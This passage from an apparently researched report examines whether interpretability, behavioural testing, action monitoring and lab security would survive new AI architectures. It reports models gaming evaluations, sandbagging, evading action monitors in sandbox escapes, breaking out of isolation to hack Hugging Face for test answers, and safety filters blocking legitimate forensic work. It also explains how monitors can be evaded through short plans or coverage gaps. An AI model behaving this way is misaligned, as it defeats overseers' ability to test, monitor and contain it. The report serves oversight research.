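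*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found a more mixed result across 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has some 35 times as many neurons. Anyone trying to follow a computation has to account for all the neurons it needs, so using a smaller share of them doesn't make larger models easier to read.

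Researchers may not need sparse autoencoders to get a sparse description of a model's computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer's own neurons describe its computation as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do. This matters for re-fitting because the neurons are already part of the network and need no separate training.

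### Whether single neurons make sense

Until recently, most researchers thought individual neurons were too muddled to be worth interpreting. In 2023 Anthropic scored the interpretability of neurons in a small model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely to separate those concepts.

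In October 2026 Cammarata, who had started the 2023 OpenAI project and works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron's positive and negative responses count as separate poles.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Much of the apparent muddle arose because neurons spread from one concept to related ones. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

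A month later, Anthropic published supporting evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes the word "John" more likely, which is right for both questions, though they are otherwise unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

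This is good evidence that the individual parts can be understood, but a monitor has to understand what they do together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A plan to deceive is presumably spread across more neurons than a fact is, and each of them might represent something harmless.

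Some apparent explanations are also illusions. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for chance matches. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

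A probe with 10,000 adjustable numbers can almost always separate 2,000 examples perfectly, whatever labels researchers put on them, so they have to test it on new examples. Even a probe that passes this test might detect something the network doesn't use, such as the fact that a text is about lying, because even a random network passes on a lot of information about its input. The neuron studies have some protection against such misleading results. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions, and Shone and Dunlap tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Overseers would need the same checks for any new architecture, where they would have less experience to help them recognize an odd result.

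### Whether different systems form the same concepts

Striking evidence that different models form similar representations comes from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for passages of text. An embedding model gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings, but different models give the same passage completely different lists. In 2025, researchers at Cornell University trained a program to translate one model's lists into another's without giving it both models' lists for any passage.

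The program learned to produce lists that looked typical of the second model, and to recover the original when it translated them back. In the best cases, the cosine similarity between a translated list and the true one reached 0.92, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. This could hardly work unless both models arranged meanings in roughly the same way. Similarly, someone could match two unlabelled maps of the same country by comparing the distances between towns.

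But these models were mostly transformers, and all had learned from human text, so their agreement may reflect the text more than the world. A comparison of a small transformer with a small version of Mamba, a state-space model, gives somewhat better evidence that different architectures learn similar features. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on both and found that most features in one had a close counterpart in the other, though both models had learned from the same kind of data.

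DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess without any human games, is a rare example of the opposite case. Researchers used linear probes to find many human chess concepts in its activations. Later researchers extracted other concepts that human games didn't seem to contain and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on puzzles that used them. So a system that learned agency first could share many of our concepts and have others that people can learn with effort. But chess has few pieces and fixed rules, and people had studied the same game for centuries. A system that learned to run factories from sensor readings might share far fewer concepts with us. Taylor notes that the experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about how common non-human concepts will become and how much they will matter.

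### Results outside the transformer

Direct tests on other architectures are mostly small but encouraging. In 2024 researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI applied three methods designed for transformers to Mamba and to RWKV, a recurrent network. They steered the models' outputs by adding to their activations, read predictions from the middle layers, and tried to recover correct answers from models they had trained to give false ones. Most of this worked. Other researchers have found meaningful features in diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise step by step. One researcher who often studies recurrent networks considers them easier to interpret than language models, but admits some bias.

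Looped models are the most relevant case, given the reports about GPT-6 Astra, and the evidence on them is worse. In 2025 researchers looked for intermediate results in the activations of Huginn, an open looped model with 3.5 billion weights, while it did arithmetic. They found only limited signs of them, and their findings depended heavily on which layer of the loop they examined and how they decoded it. A probe that works on the first pass may therefore need separate testing on later passes.

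Nobody has shown that the new findings about neurons hold in looped transformers. These models have neurons, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers of an ordinary transformer. If that were also true across loops, overseers could use one description of each neuron for every pass. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the work to transfer, perhaps until fully recurrent architectures become the norm. But the blogger points out that outsiders can't tell whether the work applies to companies' unpublished designs.

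Architecture can make a large difference to how many of a network's neurons are interpretable. In InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were. Cammarata raised the share to 99–100% with ordinary improvements to the architecture, using the same training data and keeping the network the same size. In language models, Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit), a different formula for a neuron's response, raised the share of neurons with a clear meaning from 35% to 60%, though it may have made some other features harder to find.

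These results support Cammarata's claim that muddled neurons aren't inevitable, but they also make it harder to assume that the next architecture will have clear ones. Engineers designed the improvements to InceptionV1 to help deep layers learn, and the readable neurons were a side effect. Another equally useful change could make neurons harder to read. Developers could measure readability in small versions of a new architecture before starting a large training run.

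### When the weights keep changing

Continual learning is harder for interpretability tools to handle than a single change of architecture, because the tools must be re-fitted for as long as the model keeps learning. Suppose researchers validate a deception probe on Monday. By Friday the model has learned from a week of work, so the same passage produces different activations. The probe still gives a score, but the score may no longer be accurate.

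How much this matters depends on the direction of the change. Suppose *w* has length 1, deceptive passages score 2 points higher than honest ones on average, and the alarm threshold is halfway between the two averages. During the week, the activations move by a distance of 10. If they move in a random direction among 10,000 dimensions, the typical shift along *w* is about 10/√10,000 = 0.1, and the probe works almost as well as before. If a tenth of the movement is directly against *w*, scores fall by 1. The average deceptive passage then scores at the threshold, and the probe misses about half of the deceptive passages.

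Drift of the second kind is likely if the system learns from anything that penalises what the probe detects. Taylor recommends that developers keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that they remain an independent check. That is harder to guarantee when the model is also trained on customers' reactions. A complaint from a customer who caught the model lying would penalise what the probe detects, even if the customer didn't know about the probe.

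There is some evidence that models keep part of their internal structure as they learn. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with their original versions, neuron by neuron, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If ongoing learning works the same way, researchers could follow a model's changes instead of starting again every week. But months of learning could change far more than one round of fine-tuning. Taylor wants researchers to measure whether concepts move during reinforcement learning, and whether this makes it harder to fit new tools afterwards.

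A developer could also keep a fixed set of labelled passages and run the probe on them every night. For one model this is cheap. With a million customers whose copies each learn separately, a test of 10,000 passages of 500 tokens would mean processing

1,000,000 × 10,000 × 500 = 5 trillion tokens

a night, which is on the scale of a pretraining dataset. In practice, the developer would test a sample of copies and could miss the one that had gone wrong.

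Memory stored as vectors, meaning lists of numbers, raises similar problems even if the weights never change. Today's systems keep their memories in text, so an investigator can search them for a name or a password. Investigators would need a tool to translate vector memories into text, and translation errors could hide the entry that mattered. But the system has to read its own old memories, so their format can't drift very far unless the system rewrites them. A translator trained on memories with known contents might therefore stay accurate for longer than a probe on changing weights.

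### Backstop or replacement

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al.) calls internals-based methods "a promising backstop", but not yet mature enough to make up for what overseers are losing elsewhere. Companies are starting to use linear probes in some of their products, while more advanced tools are still experimental and mainly help auditors. Methods such as these can usually uncover a hidden goal that researchers have deliberately given a model, provided the model is aware of the goal. Problems the model is unaware of, such as an isolated backdoor (a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off), are usually much harder to find.

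That judgement dates from May 2026, before Goodfire and Anthropic published their work on neurons. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published that December, still concludes that other methods can't fully replace visible reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities for related reasons. It used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including ways to catch misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't write down. Lindsey points out that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

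The move away from text also makes these methods harder to check. Researchers can test a deception probe by comparing its alarms with what the model wrote at the time. If the model writes nothing, they need another way to find out when it was being deceptive, and staged examples may not resemble real deception. So a company that plans to replace chain-of-thought monitors with probes would do better to validate the probes while its models still reason in text.

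For near-term plans, the immaturity of these methods is probably a bigger problem than their dependence on transformers. Most of them would need re-fitting after a change of architecture, and evidence from state-space and recurrent networks suggests that this is often possible. If neurons are also readable in the new system, overseers could use them to monitor it before training any new tools. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which might be good enough for the first few weeks after the change.

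## Testing what a system does

In behavioural testing, a tester sets a task, records what the system does and scores the result. The tester doesn't need to read the system's reasoning or interpret its neurons. If a company replaced its transformers with another kind of network, testers could still ask the new system to find a flaw in a program, or give it a chance to cheat or sabotage an experiment and see whether it did. People therefore commonly expect testing to survive such a change.

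Recent tests give this view some support. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether it would attack computer systems outside its task. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so no real computer is at risk. Astra carried out such attacks in these simulations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. If Astra does use recurrent depth, the same tool worked before and after a modest change in architecture.

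The harness, the software that sets the tasks and scores the answers, would need little change for a new kind of system. But testers would have to relearn elicitation, meaning how to get a system to show its full ability. They would also have to show again that the test has predictive validity, meaning that its scores predict how the system behaves in use.

### Keeping the harness

A harness needs a way to pass tasks to the system and record its output. If a new system worked on sensor readings instead of text, engineers would have to write software to translate between the two, but they could keep most of the tasks, answer keys and simulated computer networks.

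Scoring is harder to carry over. In UK AISI's cyber tests, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated environment. AISI counts going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules as cheating, and uses a language model to look for it in the full record of the tested model's reasoning and actions. If the tested system wrote down no reasoning, only its actions could be checked. The US standards agency NIST points out that tasks and scoring must also be hard for the tested model to game. A system that solves problems in an unfamiliar way may find loopholes that language models never found.

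The harness also has to contain the system. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, and it paused its riskiest tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them before resuming most of its testing that autumn. Testers would need to be at least as careful with a system whose abilities they couldn't yet estimate.

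### Relearning elicitation

A system may score low because it can't do the task or because the testers didn't bring out what it can do. Testers of language models know many ways to bring out ability, such as giving the model tools, letting it reason for longer or fine-tuning it on similar problems.

These methods can change test results a lot. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the strongest models in a minimal scaffold with the strongest agents built by outside developers on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Even the newest models in a minimal scaffold did worse than the previous generation's best agent, so a tester who used only the minimal scaffold would have been about a generation behind. The gap later narrowed, though possibly only because the problems had become too easy. AISI acknowledges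 that it may generally underestimate what models can do at their best.

Thousands of developers worked out these methods over several years, mostly because they wanted better products. Testers of a new kind of system would have far less experience to draw on. A system that learns on the job might need a month of practice to reach its full ability, so a two-day test would underestimate it. A collective might do poorly until someone found the right way to divide the work.

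The system might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but by late 2025 it had no evidence of models trying it spontaneously. Fine-tuning a model on correct answers can bring out ability it is holding back. The same method should work on AI built in other ways, as long as developers can train it to do specific things.

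### What a score predicts

A test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could consist of 200 factual questions. The model answers each question twice, once with no suggested answer and once after a user has confidently given a wrong one. The score is the share of questions on which the model switches from a correct answer to the user's wrong one.

Suppose researchers run this test on 40 language models and then review how each model treats real users. Sixteen of the 20 models with the highest scores often praise bad work or agree with bad plans, compared with only three of the 20 with the lowest scores. Frequent flattery is therefore much more likely in a model with a high score (80%) than in one with a low score (15%), which makes the test very useful.

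A quiz can predict how a model responds to someone's business plan, probably because its behavior in both cases comes from the character it learned from human writing. In that writing, people who give way on facts often praise weak work too.

A system might instead learn to pursue goals by trial and error before it learns English. Suppose its trainers graded its factual answers against an answer key, while managers rated its progress reports. It might never abandon a correct answer in the quiz but still tell a manager that a failing project was going well, because such reports had earned it good ratings. Even if the harness worked perfectly and the system did its best, evaluators could learn nothing from its perfect score about whether its reports were honest.

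The researchers couldn't repeat their validation, because they would have one system of the new kind instead of 40. They could train variants of it with different rewards and check whether the variants' scores matched their conduct, or they could review several hundred of its real conversations. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a similar review, in which a language model graded transcripts of coding agents for "overselling", or giving users a materially better impression of the work than the evidence supports. Researchers could compare such results with scores from a test given before release.

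Researchers can wait until they have seen enough cases of flattery, because it is common and one instance usually does little harm, but they can't do this with sabotage. If 3,000 tests produce no sabotage, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A system that did ten million tasks a month could still sabotage nearly 10,000 of them. This estimate also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real work.

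### Models that recognise tests

That assumption is already doubtful for language models. Taylor calls it evaluation gaming when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, and wrote in May 2026 that this was threatening the validity of some alignment audits. The same abilities could let a model behave well during training but not afterwards.

Anthropic measured how often Claude recognized its automated audits as tests. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it chose to do. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects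 that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

The complaint is reasonable, since readers need both the direction and the size of the effect to correct the test results. The method also affects the common sorting. Anthropic checked a behavioural test by reading the model's internals, so if internals-based methods stopped working, testers would know less about how far to trust the behavioural tests that were supposed to survive.

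In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December study. This is compatible with Anthropic's 43%, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the thought. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within months.

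peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect of recognition in a task that gave models an opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt also mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

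Fable 5.2 had looked unusually honest on the benchmark as a whole, cheating about 10% of the time compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose flaws nobody had planted as a trap. peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The work took only a couple of days, and one ordinary task is a small control, but the 27-point drop is hard to dismiss.

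A model like this could appear to improve without becoming any more honest. Suppose it cheats 34% of the time when it thinks the work is real and 7% when it thinks it is in a test, and that it recognises a fraction *q* of tests. Testers will measure a cheating rate of

7*q* + 34(1 − *q*) per cent.

If *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the measured rate falls from 20.5% to 9.7%, although the model cheats just as often as before in real work.

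A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In both settings, an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose moved scores substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved them substantially in the other. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

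The two results fit together quite well, because the sentence that peralice added mentioned behaviour and so hinted at the purpose of the test. Models seem to respond to what they think the tester wants. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition simply by assuming that a model really behaves worse than its score suggests.

UK AISI reports that experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, give meaningful evidence. The OpenAI study suggests that a model may misbehave in a test only because it has misunderstood the exercise. This weakens the argument for trusting bad results, which is that a model that recognises a test has every reason to behave. Taylor recommends making tests more like real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes simulated deployment, adversarial audits, and monitoring during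 training and internal use, alongside fixed tests.

A new paradigm might help testers at first. Language models have probably read a lot about safety tests in pretraining, whereas a system that learned agency first might know nothing about them. But it could learn to recognize tests by noticing that some situations have no lasting consequences. A system that kept learning after release would have an even better chance of recognizing them, because it could compare them with months of real work.

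### Watching actions in use

If tests can't show how a system will behave once deployed, developers can monitor the commands it runs, the files it changes and the messages it sends then, without looking at its reasoning. Any system that acts through ordinary software leaves records of these actions, so this method should also survive most changes in how AI is built. It works best for actions that are alarming whatever the reason, such as sending a model's weights to an unknown address.

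AISI's study shows the value and limits of this method. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest of the institute's simulated sandboxes, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering a monitor that tracked only actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all attempts when escaping required the most complicated actions.

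Complicated attempts may fail because each step is another chance to be caught. If a monitor has an independent 30% chance of detecting each step, a two-step plan escapes detection 49% of the time (0.7²), and a ten-step plan about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Overseers therefore benefit when a harmful plan needs many visible steps, and lose this advantage when models find shorter ways to do the same harm.

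A large number of actions can also make oversight harder. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) considers a monitor that covers 99% of the ways a system can affect the world. Over *n* independent actions, the chance that the monitor misses at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 actions. Most of those actions would be harmless, so this figure overstates the danger if the system avoids the monitor only by chance, but it understates the danger if the system knows what the monitor doesn't cover.

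Outsiders know little about how well companies' monitors work. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* found published information from only Anthropic and OpenAI about offline monitoring, which checks records after the event. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial examples of attacks, but not how many flagged examples get through later filters to a human reviewer. If the monitors flagged 90% of the examples and the filters kept 60% of those, reviewers would see only 54%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees have flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

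monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside a company and test its claims, including that monitors cover all internal uses and would detect a rogue system. Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

A new kind of system would give evaluators more to do. A monitor needs a baseline for normal work, and for today's monitors that baseline comes from people and language models. An unfamiliar system might set off many false alarms by doing harmless work in strange ways. In a collective, each member might take one innocent-looking step in a harmful plan, so a monitor would have to track the whole group.

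### Systems that change after testing

If a system uses continual learning, test results from before release may no longer describe it a month later. Gasser et al. (2026) write in *AI's Measurement Trap* that evaluation after release is so scarce that there is little evidence on whether measurements made before release stay accurate in use. This is a problem even for models with fixed weights, because their users and surroundings change.

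Testing again at intervals is the obvious response. If a system goes wrong at a random moment, testers examine it every *T* days, and each test has an independent chance *s* of catching the problem, the average delay before they notice is

*T*(1/*s* − 1/2) days.

If monthly tests each catch 60% of problems, it takes about 35 days on average to catch a problem. Weekly tests with the same catch rate reduce this to about eight days. These estimates assume that each test has an independent chance of catching the problem, which may not be true. If one test misses a problem, later tests may miss it for the same reason, however often they are repeated.

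When customers' copies learn separately, testers have to sample them. If one copy in a thousand is faulty, they need a sample of about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty copy. If the test also wrongly flags 1% of sound copies, each weekly round will produce about 30 false alarms and, on average, no more than three real ones, and someone will have to investigate them all.

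In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) treat auditing as the statistical problem of estimating the risk that a system in use is breaking a stated rule. They stress that the rule must be precise. COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending, looked biased to journalists who compared false alarms between racial groups. Its developer argued that it was fair by a different standard, because its scores meant the same thing for each group. The two sides disagreed about what fairness required, and more data from the same tool would not have settled that.

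For a system that keeps learning, a workable programme would probably need at least the following:

- a measurable definition of each kind of failure, agreed before testing starts
- records of real use, which someone independent of the product team samples
- new tests whenever the system has changed by a set amount, as well as at fixed dates
- frozen copies for testing, so that the system in use doesn't learn from the tests
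- saved earlier versions to return to, because full retraining takes too long in an emergency

Developers could do much of this with today's tools, but it would cost far more than one round of testing before release. They would also need outside help. Vadlamani and colleagues note that internal teams have the fullest access, but users and outside researchers often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

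### The argument from inability

A developer can avoid having to predict a system's conduct by arguing that the system couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. Google DeepMind made a case of this kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and outside reviewers examined it the following year. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and where it is running.
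2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or it lacks sufficient awareness.

If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind supported the first with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with behavioural tests.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) praises DeepMind's argument that its model is unable to scheme as unusually explicit. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months and found serious gaps. They couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on a release, or whether the "model" included memory and tools.

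They challenged the first premise by citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Each disaster required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth.

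These examples weaken the premise but don't refute it. Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers set for severe financial harm. Both cases were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate harm. An AI that planted such a fault on purpose would need some stealth to make it look innocent, though perhaps much less than DeepMind assumed.

The reviewers' criticism of the second premise is stronger. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging. The reviewers thought that tests of behaviour alone can't give enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision.

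The "or" in the second premise adds to the problem. Suppose a model has both abilities, and each test has a 10% chance of missing the one it looks for. The argument needs only one finding of inability, so it wrongly clears the model if either test misses an ability. If the errors are independent, this happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. If DeepMind required both tests to find inability, the error rate would fall to 1% with independent errors, but could be as high as 10% if the errors coincided. They might coincide because a model that understood its situation well enough to fail one test deliberately could fail the other too.

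The table shows how each step would fare with a new kind of system.

| Step | For a new kind of system |
|---|---|
| Deliberate severe harm takes stealth and awareness | Largely holds for a single system; weaker for a collective that can divide the work |
| Oversight that stops most people would also stop the AI | Depends on whether reviewers can keep up with its speed and output |
| Testers can run the tasks | Holds, with some changes to the harness |
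| Low scores show a lack of ability | Needs new elicitation |
| A lack of ability in tests means a lack of ability in use | Needs new evidence |
| The result also covers models developed before the next round of tests | Fails if a new design brings a sudden jump in ability |

The last step comes from DeepMind's published rules for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular tests will stay below the dangerous level too. This assumption relies on gradual progress, which a new paradigm could interrupt. Barrett and colleagues add that the argument depends on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to build because they make products more useful. They want anyone who makes such an argument to specify what evidence would invalidate it.

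An inability argument could still be useful at the start of a new paradigm, because early prototypes will probably be too weak to cause severe harm. Testers could use that period to learn how to elicit the prototypes' abilities and to compare test scores with behaviour in limited use. They would have to start then, because once a system is powerful enough to be dangerous, any mistake in elicitation could lead them to clear a system they should have stopped.

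## Securing model weights and laboratories

If testers clear a dangerous system by mistake, its developer can still restrict it or switch it off, as long as nobody else has a copy. A laboratory therefore has to protect its models' weights. It also has to protect its algorithmic secrets (unpublished techniques for building better AI) and its training infrastructure (the computers, software and data it uses to make and test models).

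Possible attackers include criminals, foreign intelligence agencies, the laboratory's own staff and the model itself, which might copy its own weights out of the laboratory or break into other systems. An attacker can also do harm without stealing anything. Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* counts it as a security failure if someone manages to carry out a large fine-tuning run inside the company, which could give the model new aims.

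### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale for this kind of security. It defines five levels by the strongest attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, and employees who turn against the company |
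| 4 | The most capable state agencies, in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The same agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

Hobbhahn asks for security level 4 or higher by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. That is the lowest level meant to withstand attacks by states, and any government that had fallen behind would have a strong reason to steal such an AI. Level 4 may be too low, because once a company's AI speeds up research tenfold, a rival government would probably make stealing it a top priority, and defending against that would take level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn this top level into requirements for data centres, says only that level 5 security could "plausibly thwart" such attacks.

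Security practice still needs to improve. *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, though the speaker expects weights to stay inside data centres in future. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI to make poorly funded attackers increasingly powerful, so a company that did not improve its defences could drop to a lower security level.

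### Why security should survive a new paradigm

Most security measures act on files, machines and people. Access control limits which employees and programs can open the weights, and isolation removes the connections through which data could leave. Logging records who did what. Vetting keeps out people who might be spies or easy to blackmail. If a company replaced its transformer with a state-space model, the new weights would still be a file on a server, and the same measures would protect them. With outgoing traffic capped at one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte file, whatever the model's architecture.

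*The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (Mickens, 2026) argues that what a model writes can always misrepresent what it is computing, because translating between activations and words loses information. Mickens calls this linguistic illegibility. Any safeguard that relies on a model's language could therefore miss something, including chain-of-thought monitoring, a model's criticism of its own answers, and probes for features that researchers have defined in words. So developers will always need some safeguards whose guarantees don't depend on reading the model's language.

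Mickens's main example is taint tracking. Software labels all the data a model produces, and anything computed from labelled data gets the label too. The developer decides in advance what labelled data must never influence, such as the firewall's settings or the list of people who can open the weights. If the model writes a program and the program tries to change the firewall, the system finds the label and blocks the change, whether or not the model explained its purpose honestly. Mickens also recommends running models inside simulated computers that are hard to break out of, and having outsiders audit how developers set up their sandboxes.

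Mickens writes about language models, but the conclusion should hold even more clearly for a system that doesn't reason in language. The argument depends only on the possibility of a mismatch, so evidence that today's chains of thought are mostly honest doesn't count against it. For the same reason, developers can't use it to decide how far to trust a monitor, and one that catches 95% of harmful plans is still well worth having even though it gives no guarantee.

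Isolation also avoids a theoretical problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that once a language model can use tools and external memory, nobody can decide or certify after the fact that it is safe. The argument comes from computability theory, which shows that no procedure can answer certain questions about every possible program. A developer who disconnects a computer from every network doesn't need to answer those questions, because no program on it can send anything over a network.

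But a useful model needs some connection to the world, which weakens the guarantees. If an engineer reads the model's advice and types in the new firewall setting by hand, the label disappears. At a company with 10,000 automated researchers, almost everything would carry the label, and a strict rule could stop work. The software that enforces the rules may also have flaws, which a capable model could find.

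### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, could attack computer systems. It had weakened the models' usual refusals for the test. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's team separately noticed unusual activity on its side.

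The damage seems to have been limited. The Record reported that Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models. Fortune (2026) confirmed that OpenAI's agent had also got into the systems of another company, Modal Labs. When Hugging Face tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the models' safety filters blocked some of the work, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

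Sol is a language model of the familiar kind, so the incident didn't require a new paradigm. OpenAI's isolation failed because it had weaknesses that the models were good enough to find. Isolation is still paradigm-robust, since a well-built barrier would hold against any kind of AI. But the survival of security is less reassuring than commonly assumed, because a company can carry its security over unchanged to a new kind of system and find that it is too weak.

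A laboratory's security may become too weak even if the way AI is built doesn't change. By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. RAND's security levels rank attackers by their resources, but a model like this could give anyone who controlled it some of the abilities of a large team. The model could also use those abilities itself from inside the laboratory.

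OpenAI had to respond more than once. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the resulting measures. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a halt, and a central system then stops the job's output within 35 seconds. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

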